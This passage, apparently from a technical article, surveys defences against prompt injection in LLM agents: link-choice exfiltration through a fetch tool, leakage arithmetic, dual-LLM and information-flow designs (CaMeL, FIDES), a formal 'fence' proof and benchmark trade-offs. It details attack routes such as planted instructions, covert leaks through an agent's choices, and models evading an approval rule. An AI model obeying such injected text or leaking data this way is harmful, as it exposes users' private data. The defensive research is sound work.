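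Claude's web_fetch tool, which opens web pages, had a stricter rule. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or that an earlier search or page had supplied, not ones it had made up. Willison tried the tool in the Claude app in September 2025 and concluded that an attacker couldn't use it to steal data.

Ten months later, Ayush Paul showed that an attacker could extract private data through the tool. The tool was allowed to follow links inside pages it had already fetched, so a hostile site could offer the agent a series of links and learn about the user from the ones it chose. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic told him that it had already found the weakness internally, and fixed it by no longer letting the tool follow links from fetched pages. In its developer documentation, Anthropic had listed such links among the permitted addresses and warned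 of a residual risk.

### How much a choice of pages can reveal

In Paul's demonstration, the agent's choices carried the information, so no address had to contain the secret. The same problem affects any rule that lets an agent choose freely from a set of approved pages. Rehberger points out that it applies to OpenAI's index, since an attacker's site may have many pages in it, and that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this.

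The amount of information is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent may open any of *k* pages and the attacker can see which one it opens. Each choice then carries

log₂(*k*) bits,

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 32 pages, each choice carries 5 bits, because five such questions are enough to single out one page. A series of *n* requests carries *n* · log₂(*k*) bits. A 40-bit secret has about 1.1 trillion possible values, yet the agent can reveal it with 40 / 5 = 8 requests. With 1,024 pages, it needs only four.

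Many secrets are much smaller. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits, so three requests, each to one of 32 pages, would reveal it. Whether a company plans to accept a takeover offer is one bit, so an attacker could learn it from a single request to one of two pages.

Rehberger suggests storing each page for a few minutes after the first visit, or preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. The ban on repeats does little on its own, because eight visits to different pages out of 32 still carry about 38.6 bits. The attacker needs only one more visit to get the 40-bit secret.

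The ban is more useful if requests reach the attacker out of order, which Rehberger says can happen. The attacker then learns only which of the 32 pages the agent opened. Each page gives one bit, so the attacker gets at most 32 bits, too few for the secret. But an attacker who gets 40 or more pages into the index overcomes this limit.

Capping the number of requests also helps, and Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* recommends it to developers worried about leaks. Five requests, each to one of 32 pages, can leak about 25 bits. However, the attacker might collect the rest of the data in another session, and a low cap would frustrate a user who wants thorough research.

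These figures are upper limits because the model must carry out every step correctly. In *Silent Egress*, one measure of leakage fell by 73% when the attacker split the data across several requests. Splitting was still useful to the attacker, since a filter that inspects each request separately may not flag any of them.

The formula also counts only choices that the attacker can observe. With cached browsing, the site's owner sees no requests, so the number of pages makes no difference. If the agent can reach only a short list of domains controlled by honest companies, the attacker also learns nothing, unless one of those companies lets its domain expire or accepts uploads from strangers.

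### Harm with every exit closed

Even if a developer closed every route by which data can leave, a stranger's text could still influence the model. OpenAI acknowledges that an instruction hidden in a cached page or an uploaded file can make ChatGPT give a wrong answer in Lockdown Mode. A wrong answer could even lead the user to give the data away, for example by calling a fake airline number and reading out a booking code.

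An attacker can also do damage without receiving any data. Anthropic accepts that an attacker who controls the agent in Cowork could damage the files in the folder the user selected. Making the folder read-only prevents this, but then the agent can't edit the user's documents.

Blocking outside addresses doesn't stop an attacker who already has an account in the organisation, because they can collect the data internally. In AppOmni's test of ServiceNow, an agent copied a confidential ticket into one that a low-ranking user could read. OpenAI tells administrators to allow writing only where people they trust will see the result, but in a company of 10,000 employees that may rule out most shared documents.

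Lockdown Mode also doesn't change how ChatGPT's memory works, so an instruction saved during a protected chat could carry over to a later chat where the user has turned the protection off.

Limits on what a model can read address these harms more directly, because they keep the attacker's text or the private data away from it. They also reduce the damage when a developer has overlooked a route by which data can leave. PromptArmor's demonstration exposed loan documents because the user had connected the folder that held them. The same attack on a folder of holiday photographs would have exposed only those.

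## Keeping private data and untrusted content apart

Some requests need both private data and a stranger's text, so the developer can't withhold either one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender asked for, taken from the user's recent mail. The assistant has to read the sender's email to learn what they want, and the mailbox to find it. The developer can still keep the sender's words away from the part of the system that chooses the actions.

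### Two models with different powers

In April 2023, Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which splits an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and uses the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes values between them.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to email tomorrow's departure time to their partner:

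1. The privileged model asks for the airline's latest message. The orchestrator fetches it, stores it under the name MESSAGE and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the departure time in MESSAGE. The quarantined model reads the message and answers, and the orchestrator stores the answer as TIME.
3. The privileged model requests an email to the partner containing TIME. The orchestrator inserts the real value just before sending.

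If the quarantined model read an attacker's email instead of the airline's, the attacker could make it answer with anything, including a long set of instructions. The privileged model would never read those instructions, so it would not search for password resets, but the partner would receive whatever the attacker wrote.

When the privileged model needs the answer to decide what to do next, the orchestrator can pass on an answer restricted to a fixed format, such as a number or a yes or no.

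The quarantined model is as easy to deceive as any other. If a developer gives it both a stranger's email and the user's private messages and asks it to draft a reply, the email may cause it to put secrets in the draft. The orchestrator would then send a draft that the privileged model had never read. A developer therefore has to limit what the quarantined model reads in each call, as well as what it can do.

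### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat Willison's design as one of six patterns. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they look for narrower agents that are still useful. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
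|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions | Results of actions returning to the model | Trigger a listed action, but only through the user's own prompt |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Outside data adding or changing tool calls | Change what a planned call contains, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | One document influencing how the system treats another | Get their own document misclassified |
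| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Untrusted text reaching the planner | Corrupt the values that the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | Outside data changing the program | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The prompt influencing the wording of the answer | Influence the database query or tool call made from the prompt |

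Context minimisation is the only pattern that guards mainly against manipulation by the user. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. With this pattern, the model first turns the customer's message into a search for current offers. Software then removes the message, so the model writes its answer from the search results alone.

The paper's ten case studies show that choosing a pattern takes care. An assistant that sorts files on a computer could commit in advance to using only the commands for finding and moving files, but an attacker's file could still get it to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. Map-reduce works better here because a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it concerns, say, taxes. At worst, a malicious file ends up in the wrong folder.

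The restrictions also remove abilities that users value. An agent that answers questions from a company database can write its query and analysis code without reading the results, which protects it from text planted in the database. But then it can't notice when the results don't answer the question, so it can't respond by trying a better query.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a mail assistant to lose little usefulness by following a fixed plan, since strangers' emails should rarely determine which actions it takes. The plan does have to be flexible. For example, an assistant asked to tell a user's regular collaborators about a holiday doesn't know in advance how many emails it must send.

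### Labels for secrecy and trust

A fixed plan controls which actions an agent takes, but not which data goes into them. Information flow control restricts the data, using software that labels every value the agent handles, derives each new value's label from the labels of its inputs, and blocks any action that would break the rules for the labels involved.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. The trust part records whether an attacker could have influenced the value. The secrecy part lists the people who may read it. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of permitted readers of a value *x*. If the system makes a new value *z* from *x* and *y*, then

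*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*),

so only someone who may read both inputs may read the result. The result is trusted only if both inputs are. For example, a summary of one document open to Ann, Ben and Cara and another open to Ben, Cara and Dan is open to Ben and Cara. If a stranger wrote either document, the summary is untrusted.

This also applies to a model's output. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context window influenced an answer, so the software treats every part as having influenced it.

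Before each action, the software makes two checks:

- **Trust:** an action with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it, and the values it uses, are trusted.
- **Secrecy:** a message to a set of recipients *Q* may contain a value *x* only if *Q* ⊆ *R*(*x*), meaning that every recipient may read it.

The secrecy check stops the agent from sending data to anyone who lacks permission to read it, even if an attacker is steering the agent. With the trust check alone, data might still reach someone without permission, but only because of a request that no attacker influenced. Costa and colleagues assume the user intended such a release.

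### One request, worked through

Suppose the user tells the assistant: "Send Bob the document he asked for in his last message." The request itself is trusted, and so is the plan that a model makes from it before reading any mail. The other values get these labels:

| Value | Where it comes from | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's address | The user's contacts | Trusted | The user and Bob |
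| Bob's message | The mailbox | Untrusted | The user and Bob |
| File name | A quarantined model, which finds it in Bob's message | Untrusted | The user and Bob |
| File contents | The user's documents, opened by that name | Untrusted | Those of the user and Bob who could already read the file |

The file's contents are untrusted even if the user wrote all of them, because Bob's message determined which file the software opened. An attacker who had taken over Bob's account could have named a different file.

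The trust check stated above requires the system to stop, because the email would contain an untrusted value. Costa and colleagues allow a more lenient rule for sending messages, which requires only the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted. Both come from the user, so the email passes this check.

The secrecy check then depends on who may read the file. If the user has already shared it with Bob, the system can send it without asking. If only the user may read it, the system has to stop or ask the user. A useful question would name the file and the recipient, such as "Send *Salaries 2026* to Bob?" If the user agrees, the system permits that one release.

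Bob's message might also ask the assistant to use a new address. A model could extract the address, but it would be untrusted, and the system would refuse to send anything there without the user's approval. The system would treat an address in the contacts the same way if the mail program had copied it there automatically from incoming mail.

One attack still works. Someone who controls Bob's account can ask for a file that Bob is allowed to read, and the assistant will send it, though they could probably have opened that file from Bob's account anyway.

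### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the two models with labels and a program. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL was an advance after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution to prompt injection.

According to TechSpot, CaMeL's privileged model turns the user's request into code in a reduced version of the Python programming language. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

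```
message  = last_message(sender="Bob")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document does he want?", message)
document = open_document(name)
send(to=contacts["Bob"], attachment=document)
```

The privileged model writes all four lines without reading Bob's message. A secure interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs them in order. At the second line it calls the quarantined model, which has neither tools nor memory. The interpreter records where each value came from, including that `name` came from an email and that `document` depends on `name`. At the last line it checks those records against the rules for sending, and can then send the document, block the action or ask the user.

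A program can also leak a secret through the choices it makes. Suppose a program asks the quarantined model whether a private letter mentions an illness, and emails "1" to an outsider if it does and "0" if it doesn't. Neither digit is secret, so both pass the check. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, explains that in CaMeL's normal mode the labels follow the data but not such choices. A strict mode, intended to close this leak, also labels values according to the conditions that led to them. Dongol did not analyse the strict mode, and notes that the case for CaMeL's security rests on its design, not on a formal proof.

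### FIDES

In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the planner is a model that chooses one action at a time, as in an ordinary agent, instead of committing to a complete program. The software around the model maintains the labels.

Adding labels to an ordinary agent creates a problem because everything in the context window can influence the model's next action. The whole window therefore needs a label as strict as the strictest one inside it. After the agent reads a single email from a stranger, the software treats every later decision as untrusted and blocks any action with consequences.

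FIDES avoids this by hiding text from the planner when necessary:

1. A tool returns a result, with a label on each field.
2. The software compares each label with that of the context window. If adding a field would make the window less trusted, the software stores the field in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. For an email, the planner might read the date but only the names of the variables that hold the subject and body.
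3. The planner can pass a variable to a tool unread. It can also put a question about the variable to a quarantined model, whose answer goes into a new variable with its own label.
4. If the planner needs to read a variable, it can open it. The context window then takes on that variable's label, which may rule out later actions.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels and refuses the call if it breaks a rule.

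Willison's planner never reads untrusted text. The FIDES planner may do so, but it then loses access to the actions that require trust.

FIDES can also record how much information an answer can carry. Suppose the user wants the assistant to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one contains a meeting request. The planner has the quarantined model check for a request and restricts its answer to yes or no. The answer is untrusted, but it carries only one bit, so a developer may let the planner read it and still create the event. The quarantined model then extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. An attacker could cause a false event to appear but couldn't make the planner do anything else.

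FIDES controls how data moves, but it doesn't prevent an agent's choice of actions from revealing information. CaMeL's normal mode has the same gap. Costa and colleagues accept it because closing it completely would mean forbidding almost any call with publicly visible effects once the agent had read something secret.

### What the tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks and attacks. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four environments with 74 tools between them: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and injection tasks, such as sending an attacker a security code. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment:

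| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Later versions are larger, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

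Costa and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and one type of attack, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools. Utility below is the average of the four environments' completion rates. The paper gives successful attacks as a number, not a rate:

| Design | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84% | 72% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 42% | 39% | 0 |
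| All tool results hidden, no checks | 47% | 44% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 61% | 52% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Label checks alone halved the ordinary agent's utility. FIDES recovered 8 percentage points of the lost utility, or 16 with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1. Many tasks failed because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or didn't use its ability to query the quarantined model. Both models date from 2024, so a current model would probably lose less utility.

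The zeros come from a manual review. AgentDojo's own code counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on, and Costa and colleagues removed them. The paper gives three reasons for such corrections across all the designs: the software had in fact blocked the attack, the rules allowed the action (such as a Slack message that contained no link and disclosed nothing secret), or the attacker had altered some text without changing the agent's actions or exposing private data. A zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, but some attackers may still have inserted false text.

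The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the places where attacks would appear. A company would lack this advantage. But if the labels are right, a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement should work equally well against an attacker who keeps rewording the attack.

Ji and colleagues report a better balance with their system, SEAgent. It labels whole agents, tools and databases instead of individual values, and tracks the routes information takes between them. Written rules determine which routes the software should allow, block or refer to the user. SEAgent stopped every attack in its tests, which included AgentDojo, and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. These results depend on the tools being trustworthy and on someone having written suitable rules.

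A model can also do the checking. In Ying, Wang and colleagues' *AgentVisor* (2026), a second model reviews every tool call without receiving the raw outside content. It receives only the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a short record of earlier steps. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the action serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match the request. If a call fails a check, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to correct it.

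Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65% and an average utility loss of 1.45%. They tested only hand-written attacks, not attacks optimised by computer against the defence. Corrected calls go ahead without a second review. The reviewer also isn't fully isolated, because the details of a proposed call come from an agent that has read the attacker's text.

### Withdrawing tools for good

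The label systems decide about each action separately. A simpler defence permanently withdraws tools once the agent reads anything untrusted, much as Meta's one-way switch disables communication before an agent opens internal systems. Dongol has proved that, under stated assumptions, this prevents injections from leaking anything the task couldn't already leak. Anthropic's models helped produce the proofs, and Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked them. The proofs and their definitions run to about 31,600 lines.

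A proof of security needs an exact definition of security, and the classical definition is too strict for an assistant. It requires that nothing an attacker receives depend on the user's private data. An assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times would fail this test even though it did what the user wanted.

Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but its model never obeys untrusted text. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be two possible values of the user's private data. An agent leaks the pair if an attacker can send it some text and tell from what comes back which value it holds. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair,

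the agent leaks (*s*₁, *s*₂) ⇒ the reference leaks (*s*₁, *s*₂).

If an attacker tricks the meeting assistant into sending the user's calendar, that isn't a new leak, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. But if the attacker tricks the assistant into adding a password reset code, the assistant fails the test, because the reference would never send the code, no matter what it received.

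The theorem concerns a "fence". When the agent first reads untrusted content, the software withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and nothing later in the run gives them back. Dongol proves that an agent with such a fence is relatively secure for every plan and for every way in which the model might interpret a text as an instruction. The proof assumes that:

- a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads untrusted content, and trusted software carries it out;
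- every tool call and every untrusted read passes through the software that enforces the fence, and the attacker can't observe its refusals;
- each injection causes one tool call, and the model doesn't use the private data to decide when to obey;
- the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing;
- no tool's reply depends on what the agent sent it, which rules out a search engine that the attacker runs.

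Withdrawing an agent's ability to send data fully prevents an injected instruction from using it only if the withdrawal happens before the agent reads untrusted content, or at the same moment. Suppose a plan reads a stranger's email, then a secret, and only then withdraws the sending tool. An instruction in the email can make the agent send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. If the plan instead withdraws the tool just after reading the email, the agent could still send data it already held from an earlier session.

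The definition can allow an injection to reveal much more than the assistant was meant to. Suppose an assistant is meant to tell anyone who guesses a PIN whether the guess is right. An attacker could distinguish any two PINs by guessing one of them, so the reference already leaks every pair. Under the definition, an injection that sends the whole PIN at once therefore adds no new leak, even though an honest guess would usually reveal very little. Dongol offers a stricter version that rejects this case, and the fence satisfies that version too.

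The theorem covers only leaks, so it does not apply to an injection that deletes files without revealing anything. It also does not apply to ordinary agents whose model chooses each action as it goes. Relative security does not measure usefulness either. Software that refused every call would pass, because the reference would be equally unable to do anything.

The fence blocks Bob's request because the assistant has to read his message before it can send the document, and by then the fence has removed the sending tool. For work that arrives one message at a time, Dongol allows the tools to return in a new session, but that doesn't help when one message requires both reading and sending. The user could approve the email instead, but the approval has to cover its exact contents and recipient. If the user only allows the assistant to send one email, an injection can use up that permission first.

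### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

All these designs work best when the planner can choose the actions without reading untrusted text. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether this was possible. The planner had to read the data first in 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks, compared with 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. Across all four environments, this was about 20 of the 97 tasks.

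One banking task is to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent has to get the payee and amount from the file, and FIDES blocks the payment because the file is untrusted. The user would call this a failure, but FIDES can't distinguish a genuine bill from one that an attacker has altered, so relaxing the rule for bills would let both through.

A to-do list is harder still because, if the user says "complete the tasks due today", the entries themselves are the instructions. The developer can let the quarantined model choose from a few actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. The planner can then act on the choice, but tasks that need any other action stay undone.

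### Labels that spread

Labels become stricter with every step and don't relax by themselves, so one unnecessary read can block the rest of a task. In one Slack test, the user had already named the channel for a message, but GPT-4o requested the full list of channels anyway. This made the context less trusted, and the task failed.

Secrecy labels spread in the same way. If an assistant summarises ten documents from ten teams, only people allowed to read all ten may read the summary. The user might be the only such person, even if the summary mentions nothing sensitive.

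Costa and colleagues describe one remedy, which six of them helped propose in a 2024 paper. Software identifies the parts of the context that mattered for an answer, and the model answers again using only those parts, so the new answer has to carry only their labels. The second run takes extra time, and FIDES is already slower than an ordinary agent because it queries the quarantined model.

### Rules and labels that somebody must supply

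A mail server can record a message's sender and recipients. Costa and colleagues use their addresses as the list of permitted readers, although someone may since have forwarded the message to others. Many documents have no such record. A company could give them all a cautious default label, which would block a lot of ordinary work, or have people label them by hand.

It could also treat a document as trusted once a filter has found no injection in it. The paper suggests this for some cases but warns that it weakens the guarantee. If an attacker got past the filter, every later check would accept the attacker's text as trusted.

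Someone must also decide what each tool may do with data carrying each label, and the right rule can depend on the request. For example, when a user asks for a password reset link, the assistant should return only a link from a sender the user has reason to trust. FIDES failed an AgentDojo task of this kind because its labels did not distinguish between senders.

End users who connect tools to a finished assistant are the most exposed, but Willison points out that neither the design patterns nor CaMeL helps them. Only the assistant's developer can divide the model in two or add an interpreter.

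### False content that passes as data

A separated system can carry out the right actions with the wrong contents. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest three emails to be sent to a colleague. The planner never reads the emails, and the summary goes to the correct recipient. But an attacker who wrote one of the emails can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, or one with a false claim that a meeting has moved. Agent data injection can get past a fixed plan in the same way.

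The false summary can cause further harm if the colleague also has an assistant. The summary might contain an instruction, which the second assistant would read as part of a message from a trusted co-worker. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn of such injections passing between colleagues. The second assistant would be safe only if the label stayed attached to the email, or if its own software treated a colleague's messages as untrusted.

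Costa and colleagues mention a stricter rule that requires the text of an outgoing message to be trusted, as well as its recipient. It would stop the false summary, but it would also prevent the assistant from sending anyone a summary of a stranger's email.

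## What restriction costs in usefulness

A mail assistant that can open only the airline's confirmation email can report tomorrow's departure time as well as one that can open all 20,000 of the user's messages. But it cannot start if the user asks it to deal with whatever a colleague sent this morning. How much a restriction reduces an agent's usefulness therefore depends on what people ask the agent to do.

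### Which tasks suffer

| Effect of restriction | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | Report tomorrow's departure time | One known record holds the answer |
| Loss of convenience | Write a job application from a CV and an advert | The user has to pick the two files and check the result before sending it |
| Loss of the task | Research a confidential company plan on the open web | Each search depends on the plan, so the searches can reveal it |
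| Loss of the task | Carry out the requests in a colleague's email | The email has to determine the agent's actions |

Whether a restriction is merely inconvenient or makes the agent not worth using depends on how often the user has to step in. For the research task, a developer could use Meta's one-way switch, so that the agent reads the web first, then loses its connection and opens the plan. That works for a single pass. If the plan raises a new question, the user has to word a search that doesn't reveal what the plan says, run it in a new session and bring the answer back. Doing this once is a nuisance, but someone who had to do it twenty times would probably do the research without the agent.

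*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much the user leaves open. In a fully specified request, the user gives both the action and its details, such as which file to send to whom. In a "param-open" request, the user names the action but the agent has to find the details, as when it pays a bill. In an "action-open" request, the user names no action and leaves the agent to do whatever the content says. Attacks succeeded much more often on action-open requests than on the other two.

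The requests that lose the most usefulness under restriction are therefore also the most dangerous to leave unrestricted. A developer who exempts them to keep the agent useful removes the protection where attacks are most likely to succeed. Ma and colleagues add that people typically delegate the details, so most requests are not fully specified.

In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 published defences and judged that 34 could not support tasks in which the agent must decide what to do from something it reads along the way, such as applying an if-then rule that depends on a tool's result or following instructions in a file because the user said to. They based the count on reading the designs and tested only a few of the defences.

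### Twin Agent

In *Twin Agent* (July 2026), Hu, Jacob and colleagues measured the trade-off directly by varying how much information an agent that reads untrusted text may pass to one that acts. The Explore Agent reads everything but can't take privileged actions, while the Safe Agent can act but never sees the untrusted text. Before each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a short hint.

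Let *T* be the trusted text, *U* the untrusted text and *I* the history of the Safe Agent's work. The hint *H* and the next action *A* are

*H* = explore(*T*, *U*, *I*), with at most *b* characters,

*A* = safe(*T*, *H*, *I*).

The Explore Agent can see what information the Safe Agent already has, so it needs to send only what is missing. Hu and colleagues took this idea from residual coding, a compression method. A compressed video, for example, can store the changes between frames instead of every full frame. For a long bug report, a hint might name only the faulty function and its file. Software cuts off or blocks hints that are too long, and a separate model screens each hint for signs of an injection.

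The researchers tried the design on three benchmarks. One used 232 real bug reports in which they had planted instructions, another was AgentDojo, and the third, DecodingTrust-Agent, supplied 60 tasks in finance and customer management. They allowed 200 characters per hint on AgentDojo and 100 on the others:

| Benchmark and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
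| Bug reports, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two agents, no hints | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | No defence | 96.7% | 26.7% |
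| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

Both baselines make Twin Agent look somewhat better than a fairer comparison would. Without hints, the acting agent never learned what the bug report said, so its score of zero is a poor guide to how more practical designs would perform. To save computation, Hu and colleagues limited CaMeL's planner to three attempts instead of the usual ten. CaMeL's developers had reported about 35% with ten attempts, which is still far below Twin Agent's score.

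Twin Agent completed one more of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than the undefended agent. In the Slack environment, however, it completed only 14 tasks (66.7%), compared with 19 (90.5%) for the undefended agent. Gains in the other three environments made up for this loss. With so few tasks in each environment, some of these differences may be due to chance.

To measure the trade-off, the researchers varied the limit on hints for the bug reports from 50 to 200 characters and also tested hints with no limit. Utility and attack success both rose as the limit rose. These trends are more reliable than the individual results, because the researchers measured utility on only 20 bug reports, so a single task moves the result by five percentage points. For attack success, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker completely controls the hint and has 100 rounds to improve it.

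In a harder test of the whole system, the attacker prepared a hostile hint in advance and hid instructions in the bug report telling the Explore Agent to pass it on. The Explore Agent complied every time when the researchers tested it alone. In the full run, the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. When Hu and colleagues repeated those 11 cases five times each, the attack failed in all 55 runs. They attribute the original 11 successes to the model's randomness, which an attacker can still exploit by trying again.

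The hint can also carry much more information than the restricted answers in FIDES. A 100-character hint using the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard can hold up to 657 bits, enough for a complete instruction. Twin Agent's security therefore depends on the assumption that short injections rarely persuade strong models, and the researchers offer no formal guarantee. Accepting this weaker protection lets Twin Agent avoid most of the loss in usefulness, but the system costs about twice as much to run as an undefended agent when hints are limited to 50 or 100 characters.

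### The price of checking every action

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured the drawbacks of a design that restricts what an agent does instead of what it reads. Separation of duties is the accounting principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. In Jing's version, a planner drafts an action, a gate approves or refuses it by fixed rules, an executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. A sandbox further limits the agent.

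In the September 2026 preprint, the full arrangement reduced attack success from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also appeared to refuse 11 of 54 ordinary jobs (20.4%). Jing checked each refusal and found that five were mistakes in the sandbox simulation, which had treated reading a file as writing to it. The other six (11.1%) were real refusals. With only 54 jobs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 5.2% to 22.2%.

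Jing traced the remaining refusals to two conflicting sets of rules. The gate allowed work in the main workspace and in a folder for temporary files, while the sandbox allowed writing only in the current session's folder, so the gate could approve a job that the sandbox then blocked. An engineer could prevent many of these refusals by making the rules match, though widening the sandbox would also let an attacker change more files. Limits on reading can conflict in the same way, for example if a user selects a folder that the agent's token does not cover.

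The gate added no model costs because it consists of ordinary rules. A check took 4 to 6 milliseconds when the log was empty. Finding the oldest record in a log of 50,000 lines took 676 milliseconds, which fell to 228 after Jing improved the search. With the improved search, finding a recent approval took less than a millisecond.

For comparison, Jing simply told three language models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing counted DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as completing all 30 ordinary jobs, but it let through 56 of 59 attempts to evade the rule. The completion count also overstates the model's usefulness, because it treats a request for confirmation as if the job had gone ahead. On ordinary jobs, DeepSeek's model asked for confirmation in 62.7% of calls and Claude Opus 5 in 28.0%, and a user would have noticed those interruptions.

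### How benchmarks mislead

Benchmarks can understate how much restriction reduces an agent's usefulness. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a defence can do well on AgentDojo by making the agent stick to its original plan, because only 6 of the 97 tasks require replanning along the way. Costa and colleagues, using a different criterion, had counted about 20 in which the planner had to read data first. The counts differ partly because the two groups disagree about what a plan includes. Li and colleagues treat paying a bill as plannable because the agent can foresee that it will read a file and then send money, even though it can't foresee to whom.

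One benchmark has 60 tasks that all require replanning. Each also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. GPT-4o completed 53% of them without a defence. It completed only 8% with a defence that selects the tools at the start, because that defence removed tools the agent later needed. With DRIFT, which makes a plan but can relax it, the completion rate was 30%. With CaMeL, none of four models completed a single task.

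Some restrictions reduce usefulness only during an attack. With a filter called PromptGuard2, GPT-4o completed 60% of the tasks in normal use, but 21% when the researchers planted injections. When the filter detects an injection, it discards the tool's entire output, including whatever the user needed, so an attacker who can't control the agent can still stop it from working.

*Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that a fixed defence against injections may suppress legitimate text that resembles an instruction, without anyone noticing. Suppose an airline's email tells passengers to check in by 6 pm. If the defence makes the model ignore that sentence, the user gets a summary that looks complete but omits the deadline, and a benchmark that checks only the flight number counts the task as a success.

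Other features of the tests exaggerate how much restriction reduces usefulness. Li and colleagues deliberately chose the kind of task that a fixed plan handles worst, and they told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation. In practice, a user could often unblock a task by approving one step. Few people would give an assistant only tasks that a fixed plan handles badly. If a tenth of someone's requests resembled AgentDyn's, and restriction cut completion of those from 53% to zero without affecting the rest, overall completion would drop by about five percentage points.

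A restriction also reduces usefulness more when the software does not suit it, as GPT-4o's trouble with FIDES's variable names showed. Jing's first estimate of the loss was almost double the corrected one because of a fault in the simulation. To find out how much usefulness a particular product would lose, a developer has to test it on a sample of its users' real requests, with tools built for the restricted design.

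### A worked decision

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 tasks a year, each worth $2 to its user when it succeeds. Restriction would lower the completion rate from 90% to 75%. The yearly cost is

1,000 × $2 × (0.90 − 0.75) = $300.

Suppose restriction would also prevent a data theft that would cost the user $30,000. If *p* is the chance of that theft in a given year, restriction saves an expected *p* × $30,000 that year. It pays when this saving exceeds $300, so when *p* is above 300 / 30,000 = 1%. If restriction only reduces the chance of theft, *p* is the size of the reduction.

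The answer changes greatly with the value of the data:

| Loss if the theft happens | Break-even chance per year | Expected saving at 0.1% | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 10% | $3 | $30 | $150 |
| $30,000 | 1% | $30 | $300 | $1,500 |
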